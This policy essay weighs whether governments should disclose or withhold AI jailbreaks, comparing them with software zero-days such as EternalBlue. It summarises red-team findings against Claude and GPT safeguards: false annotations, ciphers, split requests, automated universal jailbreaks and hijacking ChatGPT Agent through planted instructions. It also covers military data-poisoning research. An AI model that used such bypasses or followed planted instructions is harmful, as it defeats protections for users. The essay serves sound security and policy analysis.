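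Anthropic had AISI and CAISI test several early versions of its classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers found that false annotations in a conversation could get harmful material past the classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched that weakness. They also disguised prohibited requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic used the results to improve its filters.

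The government testers also built a system that automatically improved weak attacks, and used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this jailbreak to strengthen its safeguards when it described the work in September 2025. It therefore revealed that the flaw existed before it had finished addressing it, which software companies following coordinated disclosure usually avoid. This probably did no harm, because Anthropic revealed so little about the attack. Waiting for a complete fix would also be hard, since there may never be one.

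### How CAISI nearly missed a serious flaw

CAISI's team used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how OpenAI had built it, then attacked the released version. The team found two software vulnerabilities, which it initially thought were useless to an attacker because of other security measures.

CAISI's team later found that this was wrong, because they could get around those measures by hijacking the agent, which means planting instructions that the agent follows as though they came from its user. OpenAI says the testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the vulnerabilities.

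The two vulnerabilities CAISI found show why it is hard to write a simple rule about which flaws a government must disclose. If the rule covered only flaws that an attacker could use, neither would have seemed to qualify when CAISI found them. The danger became clear only when the same people kept working and combined skills from ordinary hacking and from AI. A rule that required testers to report even apparently harmless flaws would be safer, but it would also send developers many reports that turned out not to matter.

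### Universal jailbreaks in every system

UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute says it has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would have.

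Finding weaknesses in AI safeguards has become harder in some cases. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's safeguards required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, which AISI puts at about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

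The UK government cites the testing as evidence of "huge strides" in safeguards. The comparison shows that a determined company can make jailbreaking much harder, but it covers only two systems, and AISI says that biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI also found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

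AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defenses. More capable models were not reliably safer, so a developer who neglects its safeguards can't expect a smarter model to solve the problem. In data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted (R² = 0.097). This is mildly encouraging, because it means testers' reports can make a difference if developers are willing to spend money acting on them.

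Seven hours is a short time for a well-funded criminal group. The figure is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of what an ordinary attacker would need, because AISI's experts are among the best in the field and sometimes work with inside help. Comparisons between systems are more informative than any single number, provided that the testers had similar help each time.

### The 2026 models

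According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that no one had found a universal jailbreak for a defense it described, after more than 1,700 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts. The next month AISI published an automated method for finding jailbreaks, which CNAS says made them easier to discover. CNAS does not mention whether AISI told developers first. In April, AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours.

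AISI's results on GPT-5.6 were worse for the developer, OpenAI. Over several rounds of testing and repair, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber safeguards every time, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits. They also seemed to leave the model as good at hacking as before, judging by its scores on public tests. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

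OpenAI had already made a serious effort to test the safeguards. Four private companies started testing them on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best attack it found at first let the model complete 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, but none after repairs.

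AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks after OpenAI had repaired the old ones. This makes it hard to believe that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem, as the private testing and automated search alone might suggest. The number of reported flaws that a developer has fixed is therefore a poor guide to how many are left. The private companies had much the same access to the safeguards as AISI, and it would be useful to know whether they also found new attacks after each repair.

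OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and that it wants to make them require considerable time and effort from an attacker. It worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task, because a serious cyberattack can take hundreds of exchanges with the model and an attacker would have to keep finding new ways past the safeguards. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but some of AISI's jailbreaks were the kind OpenAI most wants to prevent, because they were universal and lasted through long hacking tasks.

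OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement and says that both internal and external testing support it.

The improvement is large, and the figure doesn't include the further protection from classifiers. But OpenAI chose the tests, and they use a fixed set of attacks, whereas AISI's experts try something else when a model refuses. The evidence of progress would be more convincing if AISI's experts spent weeks testing the complete system and found no universal jailbreak.

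### Conflicting accounts of Claude Fable 5

AISI also broke some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, says AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer sessions in which the model works as an agent.

However, Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. The two accounts are compatible if AISI's jailbreak worked for only a limited range of requests. They might also be compatible if AISI attacked an early version and Anthropic blocked the method before launch, although Anthropic's statement would then be a little misleading.

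It matters which explanation is right. A narrow jailbreak that works in long sessions could still be dangerous if it covers something like writing exploits, but a universal one would mean the main defense had failed. CNAS calls the GPT-5.5 jailbreak universal but does not use that word for AISI's, so the first explanation seems more likely. It would be easier to be confident if AISI had published its own statement about how far the attack reached.

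CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards. After the Commerce Department restricted the model in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique behind the dispute, and CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". That is a striking judgment of the older safeguards, since CAISI is part of the department that had just restricted the model. But the phrase comes from Anthropic, which gave no figures for how long CAISI tested the safeguards or what got past them.

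The test was at least a proper check of a repair. Disclosure works best when the people who found a flaw, or others with similar skills, can confirm that the fix holds. AISI never got to do this for the final version of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A voluntary agreement need not prevent such a release, and a developer with a launch date will often be tempted to go ahead.

### Who tells the public

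Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from the companies whose models failed them. OpenAI and Anthropic described the institutes' findings in posts on September 12, 2025. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to those posts for details of the findings.

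There are good reasons to let the developer publish first, since it knows which details would help an attacker and whether the repair is finished. OpenAI calls the safeguards section of its GPT-5.6 system card a public summary of a longer internal report that contains information attackers could use.

A company also decides how much to say about a flaw that is merely embarrassing. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the failed check on GPT-5.5 and AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6, since neither makes the company look good. But readers have to trust that less candid developers would do the same. If a government institute found a serious weakness in a model and the developer left it out of the system card, the public would have no obvious way to find out.

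AISI publishes some results itself, but it often removes the names. In the trends report, UK AISI says it does not intend to compare particular models or developers, and it doesn't identify the system that its expert broke in ten minutes. This probably helps keep companies cooperating, since few would volunteer for a public ranking they might lose. It also puts customers at a disadvantage, because a hospital or bank choosing between AI products would want to know which one gave way to a jailbreak that was already public.

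In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation describing weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. By contrast, the American companies that work with CAISI under voluntary agreements have mostly been able to announce their own flaws after repairing them.

Politics may explain some of the difference, because CAISI's jobs include keeping the government informed about international competition in AI. But the case for publication is stronger for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. UK AISI notes that cheap, basic techniques can remove such a model's trained refusals altogether. A private report could help DeepSeek with its next model and the service it runs itself, but it would not help a company already using a downloaded copy. A public warning might persuade that company to add protections or choose a different model.

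Publication would be harder to defend if it included a new method of attack. Criminals learn little from a report that a model often fails against well-known jailbreaks, because they could quickly find that out themselves. An institute could reasonably publish a model's failure rate and keep a new jailbreak private, and the developer's nationality shouldn't affect what the institute publishes.

### What the agreements leave out

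Neither AISI nor CAISI has published the full terms of its agreements with developers, so outsiders have to rely on announcements. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support information sharing and voluntary product improvements. NIST mentions no duty to tell a developer about every flaw and no deadline for doing so. The VEP has exceptions, but it gives an agency seven business days to disclose a software vulnerability after the board decides in favor of disclosure.

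There is also no public count of the AI flaws that either institute has found, reported or kept to itself. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how many flaws it found, because one evaluation can produce a dozen or none. By comparison, the single page that ODNI released about the VEP for 2023 at least gives the number of flaws the government disclosed.

In every case that AISI, CAISI or a developer has described, the institute told the developer what it had found. However many such cases are published, they don't show whether the institutes also kept some flaws back, such as their best jailbreaks. A developer can write only about the flaws it knows of, so a withheld flaw would be missing from the system card and every other company document.

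The way the institutes work is the better reason to think that they report most of what they find. Their testers talk to the developer's engineers weekly or even daily, and often attack the same system again a few weeks later. AISI also gives helping developers as one of its two purposes. Hiding a good jailbreak would be difficult during a joint project on the developer's own servers, where the developer can often see the test traffic. It would be much easier in a classified setting, where the developer may see very little of what the testers do.

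The agreements also seem to contain little about other companies. Suppose AISI finds a jailbreak in an OpenAI model and suspects it would also work on Google's models. To warn Google properly, it might have to describe how OpenAI's safeguards work, which OpenAI shared in confidence. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* says that the company is testing a process with other developers for telling one another about significant risks and how to reduce them, and that nobody yet knows the best practice. Such a process could pass on a warning without a government revealing one company's secrets to another, but only if the first company chose to take part.

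Information has also started to flow from developers to governments. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas related to national security, and to the protections on those models.

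Under these promises, officials will learn of more AI flaws that they did not find themselves. When Anthropic reports a flaw in its own model, officials have nothing to disclose to the company, because it already knows. But a jailbreak that Anthropic reports might also work on a competitor's model, and an agency could then use it there. The NCSC makes a promise to people who report software flaws, but neither the American nor the British government has published a similar one for jailbreaks.

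## The case for keeping some flaws secret

The best-known defenders of keeping flaws secret have worked in intelligence or cybersecurity for the American and British governments. They were writing about software, and most wanted to withhold only a minority of flaws. Rob Joyce was the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator when the Trump administration published the VEP charter. He wrote in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing* that withholding every flaw would be irresponsible and that disclosing every one would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". Levy, of the NCSC, called full disclosure naive but said that a flaw like the one behind WannaCry would "almost certainly" be reported to the vendor under the British process, according to Bailiwick Express.

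Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, security consultants who used to work for intelligence agencies, went much further in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016). They argued that the American process damages intelligence work while doing almost nothing for defense.

### Access for spies and police

An agency that discloses a flaw loses whatever it could have learned by using it. Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, wrote that this might be intelligence that could stop a terrorist attack, prevent the theft of American intellectual property, or reveal a worse flaw that hackers are already using. For example, an agency that breaks into a hacking group's computers can study the group's tools and then get vendors to repair the flaws those tools depend on.

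Rick Ledgett, who had left his post as the NSA's deputy director four months earlier, argued in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (2017) that hacking tools protect American and allied troops every day and that giving them up would lead to deaths. Aitel and Tait say the police also need zero-days to open a locked iPhone, read an encrypted message or find out where a user of the anonymity network Tor is browsing from.

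Aitel and Tait are most persuasive when they discuss the alternatives to hacking. Intercepting messages in a foreign country used to put agents in danger, whereas hackers can do it remotely. A government that can't break into one suspect's phone may instead collect everybody's traffic, which is worse for innocent people's privacy.

One reply is that spies rarely need zero-days. In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2016) quoted an official who said that state hackers don't commonly rely on them, because a persistent intruder can get into a big corporate network by easier routes. Aitel and Tait argue similarly that disclosing zero-days would prevent few attacks on Americans. But if attackers have so little need for zero-days, agencies should also be able to give up more of them than Ledgett suggests.

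The reply works less well for a locked phone, since its owner may be dead or refuse to talk, so the argument from access supports keeping some flaws for difficult targets. Daniel wanted agencies to explain how badly they needed the intelligence and whether they could get it another way, which seems about the right test.

Aitel and Tait want a much larger store than that test would allow. They say an agency needs a fresh set of working exploits after a leak like the Shadow Brokers', and sometimes needs a separate set of tools for a single target so that nobody can connect that operation to its others. This is a sensible way to run a spy agency, though a larger store also gives thieves more to steal. *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs*, published in Just Security, responded that the two men had missed the purpose of the process, which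 is to weigh the needs of intelligence agencies against other interests.

Spy agencies can get help from a powerful AI model without a jailbreak. In June 2026 Semafor wrote that the NSA was reportedly hacking with Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. An agency with Mythos has little reason to keep secret a jailbreak that gets ChatGPT to write malware.

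Other people's AI agents are more attractive targets. If a foreign official lets an agent read her email and book her travel, an agency that hijacks it, as CAISI hijacked ChatGPT Agent, could get much of what it would get from her phone. The agency could also get in through the software around the models. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's threat researchers counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. Half of those that became public in 2026 affect frameworks for running AI agents, such as Langflow, and attackers can exploit some of these flaws by planting malicious instructions. The argument for keeping such a flaw secret is about as strong as it would be for a flaw in Windows, and so is the objection, because a hospital may use the same framework as the foreign official.

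Criminals also use AI agents, and keeping those agents' flaws secret could protect the victims. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, says its own testing found that defenders can mislead an attacker's agent, for example with planted files and false passwords. If a government found an especially effective way to do this, telling the developer could help attackers, because the developer might train its next model to resist it. But a model that is easily misled also endangers honest users, whose agents read emails and websites that criminals have written. Honest users probably outnumber attackers by a wide margin, which favors disclosure.

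The choice is simpler when criminals run their own copy of an open-weight model. If police found a way to make a fraud gang's chatbot reveal its operators' instructions, they would gain little by telling the model's developer, who couldn't change the gang's copy. The developer could still use the report to improve its next model, so police might reasonably keep the flaw secret until they had made their arrests and then report it.

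### Rivals that keep their own flaws

Joyce and Ledgett both compared full disclosure to disarmament because they expected no other country to follow. Joyce knew of no nation that discloses every flaw it finds. Ledgett thought that America's allies would also withhold flaws they found, and might stop trusting the United States with their secrets if it disclosed everything it found.

They are probably right about other countries, but the comparison with weapons is misleading. Scrapping a missile doesn't make a country any safer from other countries' missiles, but when the United States gets a flaw in Windows repaired, it protects its own computers and takes the flaw away from any rival that has also found it.

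Defenders of retention doubt that rivals have found the same flaws. Joyce wrote that the government can't see what its adversaries are discovering, so its disclosures are unlikely to close the holes those adversaries use. That conclusion doesn't follow, because officials who can't see which flaws adversaries hold can't tell whether the overlap is large or small. Aitel and Tait say, more carefully, that there is no clear evidence of an overlap between American zero-days and those of Russia and China. But there wouldn't be much evidence if all three countries kept their collections secret.

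Ledgett's figures also make the danger of disclosure look smaller. He says the NSA discloses 90 percent of the flaws it finds, while most governments do not disclose theirs. The United States has therefore disclosed far more than its rivals for years, apparently without disarming itself. He could answer that the 10 percent it keeps secret contains the flaws that matter.

With AI, a government can more often help its own side without also helping its rivals. Aitel and Tait accept that a flaw is too dangerous to keep if Americans often use the software and their adversaries rarely do. A jailbreak in a model used mainly by American companies would be such a flaw. But no American agency would want to tell Beijing about a flaw in a model that only the Chinese army uses.

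The case for secrecy is harder to judge for flaws in open-weight models, because these models cross borders easily. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer at Cyber Command, said the command was building systems that could switch to "an open-source made-in-China model" if its operators wanted one, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). If an American spy agency kept a flaw in such a model secret to use against Chinese targets, it could leave an American military system with the same flaw.

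### Nobody but us

If only the NSA can exploit a flaw, keeping it secret does the public very little harm. This idea is called "nobody but us", or NOBUS. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Buchanan describes it as how the United States has for decades handled the fact that its friends and enemies use the same technology.

Michael Hayden, who has directed both the NSA and the CIA, explained where the idea came from in The Cipher Brief's *Can You Ask a Spy Not to Spy?*. In the 1990s, he said, a weakness hardly counted as a vulnerability unless you had "eight acres of Cray supercomputers in the basement". A flaw in an encryption method, for example, might be useless to anyone without that much computing power. But he also said that zero-days are now easy to find and that both states and criminals use them.

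Critics of NOBUS cite many examples. Schneier (2014) notes in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that two researchers independently found Heartbleed within two days of each other. In a reply to an article by Aitel, published by Common Dreams (2016), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that the NSA had bought vulnerabilities from Vupen, a French broker. Unless Vupen promised not to sell them to anyone else, the agency had no good reason to think it was the only owner.

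A writer for Lawfare, a website about national security law, answered that such examples prove only that some particular judgments were wrong, and that the real technical question is how long an agency can keep its exclusive access. The logic is fair, but an agency has to guess the answer without knowing who else is looking for the same flaw. AI has made it riskier to guess that access will last a long time. For example, The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how eleven people reported the same bug in an online store within six weeks.

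For AI flaws, computing power would no longer give a spy agency the lead it had in Hayden's day, because developers run their own large automated searches for jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. An agency might gain a lead from inside access to a developer's safeguards, but it would probably lose that access if it used it against the developer's customers.

An agency that has stolen a copy of a rival's military model can more plausibly claim that a flaw in it is NOBUS ("nobody but us"). Hardly anyone outside the rival's forces could test the model, so an attack on it might stay exclusive to the agency until the rival retrained it.

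### What disclosure can expose

Disclosing a flaw can be dangerous for an agency that has already used it. Aitel and Tait explain that a smart hacker assumes the target keeps a complete recording of its network traffic. When Microsoft tells its customers how to recognize an attack on a newly announced flaw, security staff at a Russian target can search their old recordings for the same pattern. If they find it, they can trace the software that American hackers left on their machines. The Americans may not learn for a long time which machines the Russians have discovered, and until then they may be collecting whatever the Russians want them to see.

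Aitel and Tait reject a popular compromise that would let an agency use a flaw for a short period before having to disclose it. They say an agency needs about two years to make full use of a vulnerability, because very few people can turn one into an exploit that works reliably against modern defenses. A short deadline would waste much of that work and still expose the operations that had already used the flaw.

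According to The CyberWire, Aitel has also argued that flaws are linked. A flaw of little use to an attacker may be in the same part of a program as a very useful one, so reporting the first can lead other people to the second. The report can also teach an adversary a technique it didn't know was possible.

These drawbacks are real, but disclosure endangers past operations only if an agency has used the flaw. The argument is therefore partly a reason to decide whether to report a new flaw before using it. Even after a flaw has been used, the danger doesn't always prevent disclosure, since agencies may already have used some of the ten retained flaws that the US government disclosed in 2023. Aitel and Tait also concede that disclosure can sometimes protect a secret, since a government can get an enemy's zero-day repaired without revealing how it learned about the flaw.

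Disclosure can also harm the public. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its public disclosure, according to Help Net Security. That speed is a good reason for vendors and their customers to patch quickly, but it only weakly supports government secrecy, because customers will face the same rush to patch whenever the flaw becomes public.

An agency would face different risks if it disclosed a flaw in a hosted AI model. The developer can change its safeguards without publishing a patch, so a foreign government would have much less to search for in its old recordings. But the developer may have its own logs, and once it knew how a hijacking technique worked, it could search them for earlier uses, including the agency's. An American developer might then be more likely than Russia to discover the agency's past operations.

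Aitel's point about linked flaws applies well to jailbreaks. If one cipher can hide a forbidden request from a classifier, others probably can too. An agency that wanted to keep using ciphers would have a reason not to report even one of them. But users stand to gain from a report, because it can lead the developer to fix a whole family of attacks, as Anthropic tried to do when government testers showed it an encoded jailbreak.

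### Research on attacking military AI

Secrecy is easiest to defend when the flaw is in an enemy military's AI. No American official, for example, would tell China that a printed pattern could hide a tank from its drones.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research on new military technology, has a program on attacks of this kind called SABER. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have known since 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate the model, but nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the security risks to battlefield AI are "largely unknown". The program will build a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, for AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, justifies the work on another DARPA page by saying that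 American troops deserve to know their AI is secure.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes red-team exercises that each last about a week. The red team can place printed patches where a camera will see them, corrupt a system's training data, or use hacking and electronic warfare to reach the AI. DARPA varies how much the attackers know about their target. It judges them by how badly they degrade the system and the decisions of the human supervising it.

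Some of DARPA's answers to bidders suggest an interest in offense. When one bidder asked about attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that this was in scope. It expects Cyber Command to be among the users of the results, and it wants attacks that work on many different systems. It also wrote that SABER is interested in assessing vulnerabilities but "is not interested in defense". However, the red team will share feedback with the target systems' operators, so the American side should learn about its own weaknesses even if the methods stay secret.

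DARPA's SABER program concentrates on smaller models that classify what a sensor picks up, and excludes generative models like the chatbots that AISI and CAISI test. One contractor, BAE Systems, will develop "counter-AI" techniques for the program, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*.

Some military writers want programs for attacking adversaries' AI. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published at West Point, argues for secretly corrupting the data that adversaries use to train military AI, so that their drones misidentify American equipment. An essay in The Forge, on an Australian Defence website, argues that Australia's future lies in breaking its adversaries' AI. Both are proposals, and neither shows that a government has adopted the idea.

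The main objection is that armies don't build AI entirely from their own designs and data. A Chinese drone's vision system may share its design or some of its training data with an American drone or a civilian car. A pattern that fools one could fool the others, and corrupted data in a public collection would reach everyone who trained on it. DARPA's interest in widely applicable attacks adds to this worry. A military that wants to keep such an attack secret should at least test it on its own side's equipment first. SABER could do that for American drones, but testing civilian cars doesn't seem to be part of its job.

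### Attacks kept as tests

A tester may also have a defensive reason to withhold an attack. Machine-learning researchers normally keep some examples out of a model's training so they can test it fairly later. If they trained the model on every example, a high score might mean only that it had memorized the answers. The same problem arises when a developer trains its classifiers on every jailbreak that testers report.

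An institute that had found twenty attacks on a model could report fifteen and keep five to try on later models. Reusing the same five would also make results easier to compare than having experts invent new attacks for each model.

This is very different from keeping a flaw for spying. The institute wants the safeguards to succeed, and it loses nothing if the developer blocks all five attacks without having seen them. It can tell the developer that the attacks exist, how much harm they could do and how often they work. A spy agency has to hide all of this, because it can use a flaw only until someone fixes it.

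The objection is that users remain exposed while the institute waits for the next model. If one of the five attacks reliably helps with hacking, a criminal who finds it can use it during that time. AISI's experts also seem to have little trouble devising new tests, given their repeated success against GPT-5.6. An institute could report an attack at once and write a variation on it to test the next model, though the comparison between models would then be less exact.

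The safest attacks to keep are those the current model already blocks, and the institute can still use them to test whether a later model has become weaker. Keeping an attack that works on a model the public is using is much harder to justify, except perhaps for a few weeks while the developer finishes a repair that the institute wants to check. There is also a risk that an intelligence agency could borrow the five attacks and use them to harm people, even if the institute kept them only for testing.

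### The public evidence on AI flaws

There seems to be no public evidence that any government has kept an AI flaw for its own use. The NSA's reported work with Mythos uses AI to attack other systems. SABER comes closer, because its red team will develop secret attacks on AI, but DARPA has not said that anyone is keeping a particular flaw to use against an enemy. The stated aims of the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center are defensive and include detecting and countering AI vulnerabilities that affect the United States and its allies.

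The lack of public evidence that agencies keep AI flaws secret doesn't tell us much, because an agency would publish nothing whether it knew twenty ways to hijack a Chinese AI agent or none. The American government hid the existence of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) for four years. DARPA's SABER program is secret, and its researchers need the agency's approval before they publish anything.

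Intelligence agencies may soon be better able to find AI flaws without the developer noticing. Defense One (2026) reported in August on discussions about giving the NSA access to AI models. That access could mean using a company's own service or running a copy of the model inside a government system.

American agencies are known to stockpile software exploits, as Defense One (2026) noted in April, which is a reason to suspect that they keep AI flaws too. But they may not want many AI flaws yet, because a jailbreak can stop working when the developer changes its safeguards, and ordinary exploits still get spies into most of the systems they want to enter. At least one government has probably kept a flaw in a rival army's AI, but it is much less likely that any has kept a jailbreak for ChatGPT.

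## The case for telling the developer by default

Most people who criticize spy agencies for keeping flaws secret accept that an agency will sometimes need to. According to emptywheel's *Rick Ledgett's Straw Malware* (2017), Ledgett portrayed his opponents as absolutists when most of them only wanted a sensible review process that outsiders could follow. Healey is one of these more moderate critics. President Obama made disclosure the default in January 2014. Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* concludes that the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw it used in 2016 to get into the iPhone of the San Bernardino murderers.

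Microsoft wants something closer to an absolute rule. In February 2017 it called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report vulnerabilities to vendors instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the call two days after the WannaCry attack, in Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). Microsoft has an obvious interest in getting free help with its own mistakes, but its customers would get the repairs too.

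Schneier (2017), in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, proposed that an agency must disclose a flaw within six months, though it could appeal for another six in exceptional circumstances. He thinks vulnerabilities are plentiful enough for agencies to rely on a steady supply of new ones, and that each one they disclose would improve the country's defenses. As an example of how such improvements last, Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, cites 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla found in its Firefox browser using Mythos and then fixed, so that attackers can never use them again.

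Aitel and Tait would object that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw, but that estimate dates from 2016, and AI has probably shortened the time needed since then. Joyce (2026) wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that the development of zero-day exploits "has gone exponential". If hackers can now write a working exploit much faster, an agency loses less by giving up an old one.

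The written policies of the American and British governments already favor disclosure, so the disagreement is mostly about how easily an agency should be able to override that preference. Both sides argue about EternalBlue more than any other case.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The NSA used its hacking tool EternalBlue for more than five years before it told Microsoft about the flaw the tool exploited. According to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald, early versions crashed so many targets that staff nicknamed the tool "EternalBlueScreen". At that stage, the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

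NSA officials knew how dangerous EternalBlue was, and some discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. One former employee called the intelligence it gathered "unreal". Another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite", and worried that a target might notice the exploit and use it to break into computers across the American military.

The NSA then lost control of the tool:

- **August 2016:** The Shadow Brokers published a first set of NSA exploits. A former senior official said the Obama administration decided that the NSA should warn the affected vendors, since the leak had already reduced the exploits' value for intelligence.
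- **March 14, 2017:** Microsoft released a patch for the EternalBlue flaw. The NSA had told the company about it after learning of the theft.
- **April 14:** The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- **May 12:** The WannaCry attack began.
- **June 27:** Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in an attack known as NotPetya.

WannaCry locked the files on a computer, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the National Health Service's 236 trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals, and infected another 603 health organizations, most of them family doctors' practices. Hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The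 damage would have been worse if a security researcher hadn't activated a kill switch on the evening of the attack. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from $4 billion to more than $8 billion.

NotPetya also demanded a ransom, but the demand seems to have been a cover for sabotage. A week after the attack, the attackers had collected only about $10,000, according to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, which also cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in global losses. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley hospital group lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

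The NSA's secrecy can't account for all of this damage, because NotPetya could also spread without EternalBlue. But WannaCry relied heavily on EternalBlue, and the criminals behind WannaCry didn't have to find the flaw or write the exploit themselves.

### Thieves can steal a store of flaws

Smith compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. A former White House cybersecurity official replied in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry* that the military would respond to such a theft by guarding its missiles better rather than scrapping them. He blamed the NSA for losing the tool but not for using it, because the intelligence it produced had probably saved lives. He also saw no evidence that the agency was hoarding large numbers of flaws it never used.

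He is right that a theft doesn't show that an agency should never have had the tool. But he underestimates how much the missile comparison supports Smith. A thief can fire a stolen missile only once but can copy a stolen exploit for anyone who wants it. Even an agency that doesn't hoard exploits can lose the ones it uses most, as the NSA did.

Agencies have failed to keep their hacking tools secure, which makes the advice to guard them better less convincing. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, allegedly took almost the agency's entire library of hacking tools, including ones identical to the Shadow Brokers' tools, though it is unclear how the group got its copies. WikiLeaks published vulnerabilities from the CIA's collection. A Chinese hacking group was reportedly using related NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

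More recent cases involve contractors. Peter Williams was a manager at Trenchant, the hacking division of the defense company L3Harris. CyberScoop reported that he admitted taking at least eight exploits or exploit components meant for the American government and its allies. In 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison for selling them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The NSA could lose flaws this way even if security in its own buildings were perfect.

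In March 2026, Google's security researchers described Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that worked against versions of Apple's software released between September 2019 and December 2023 (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Coruna*, 2026). CyberScoop reported that researchers had found traces of the kit in operations by a spyware vendor's customer, Russian hackers attacking Ukraine, and Chinese criminals.

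Coruna may have started as an American government tool. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* quotes Rocky Cole of the security company iVerify, who considers this very likely, and a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had built at least part of it. Neither account proves this or shows that Williams sold Coruna. If they are right, though, both a rival state and ordinary criminals have again obtained American exploits, nine years after WannaCry.

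These cases show that an agency shouldn't treat theft as a remote possibility when it decides whether to keep a flaw that could shut down hospitals. They don't give a rate of theft, because nobody outside government knows how many exploits agencies have kept safely, and some thefts may have gone unnoticed.

### The patch that hospitals did not install

The hospitals were vulnerable to WannaCry even though the NSA had disclosed the flaw and Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before the attack. England's health service had sent critical alerts in March and April telling its organizations to install the patch. Before the attack it had also inspected cybersecurity at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

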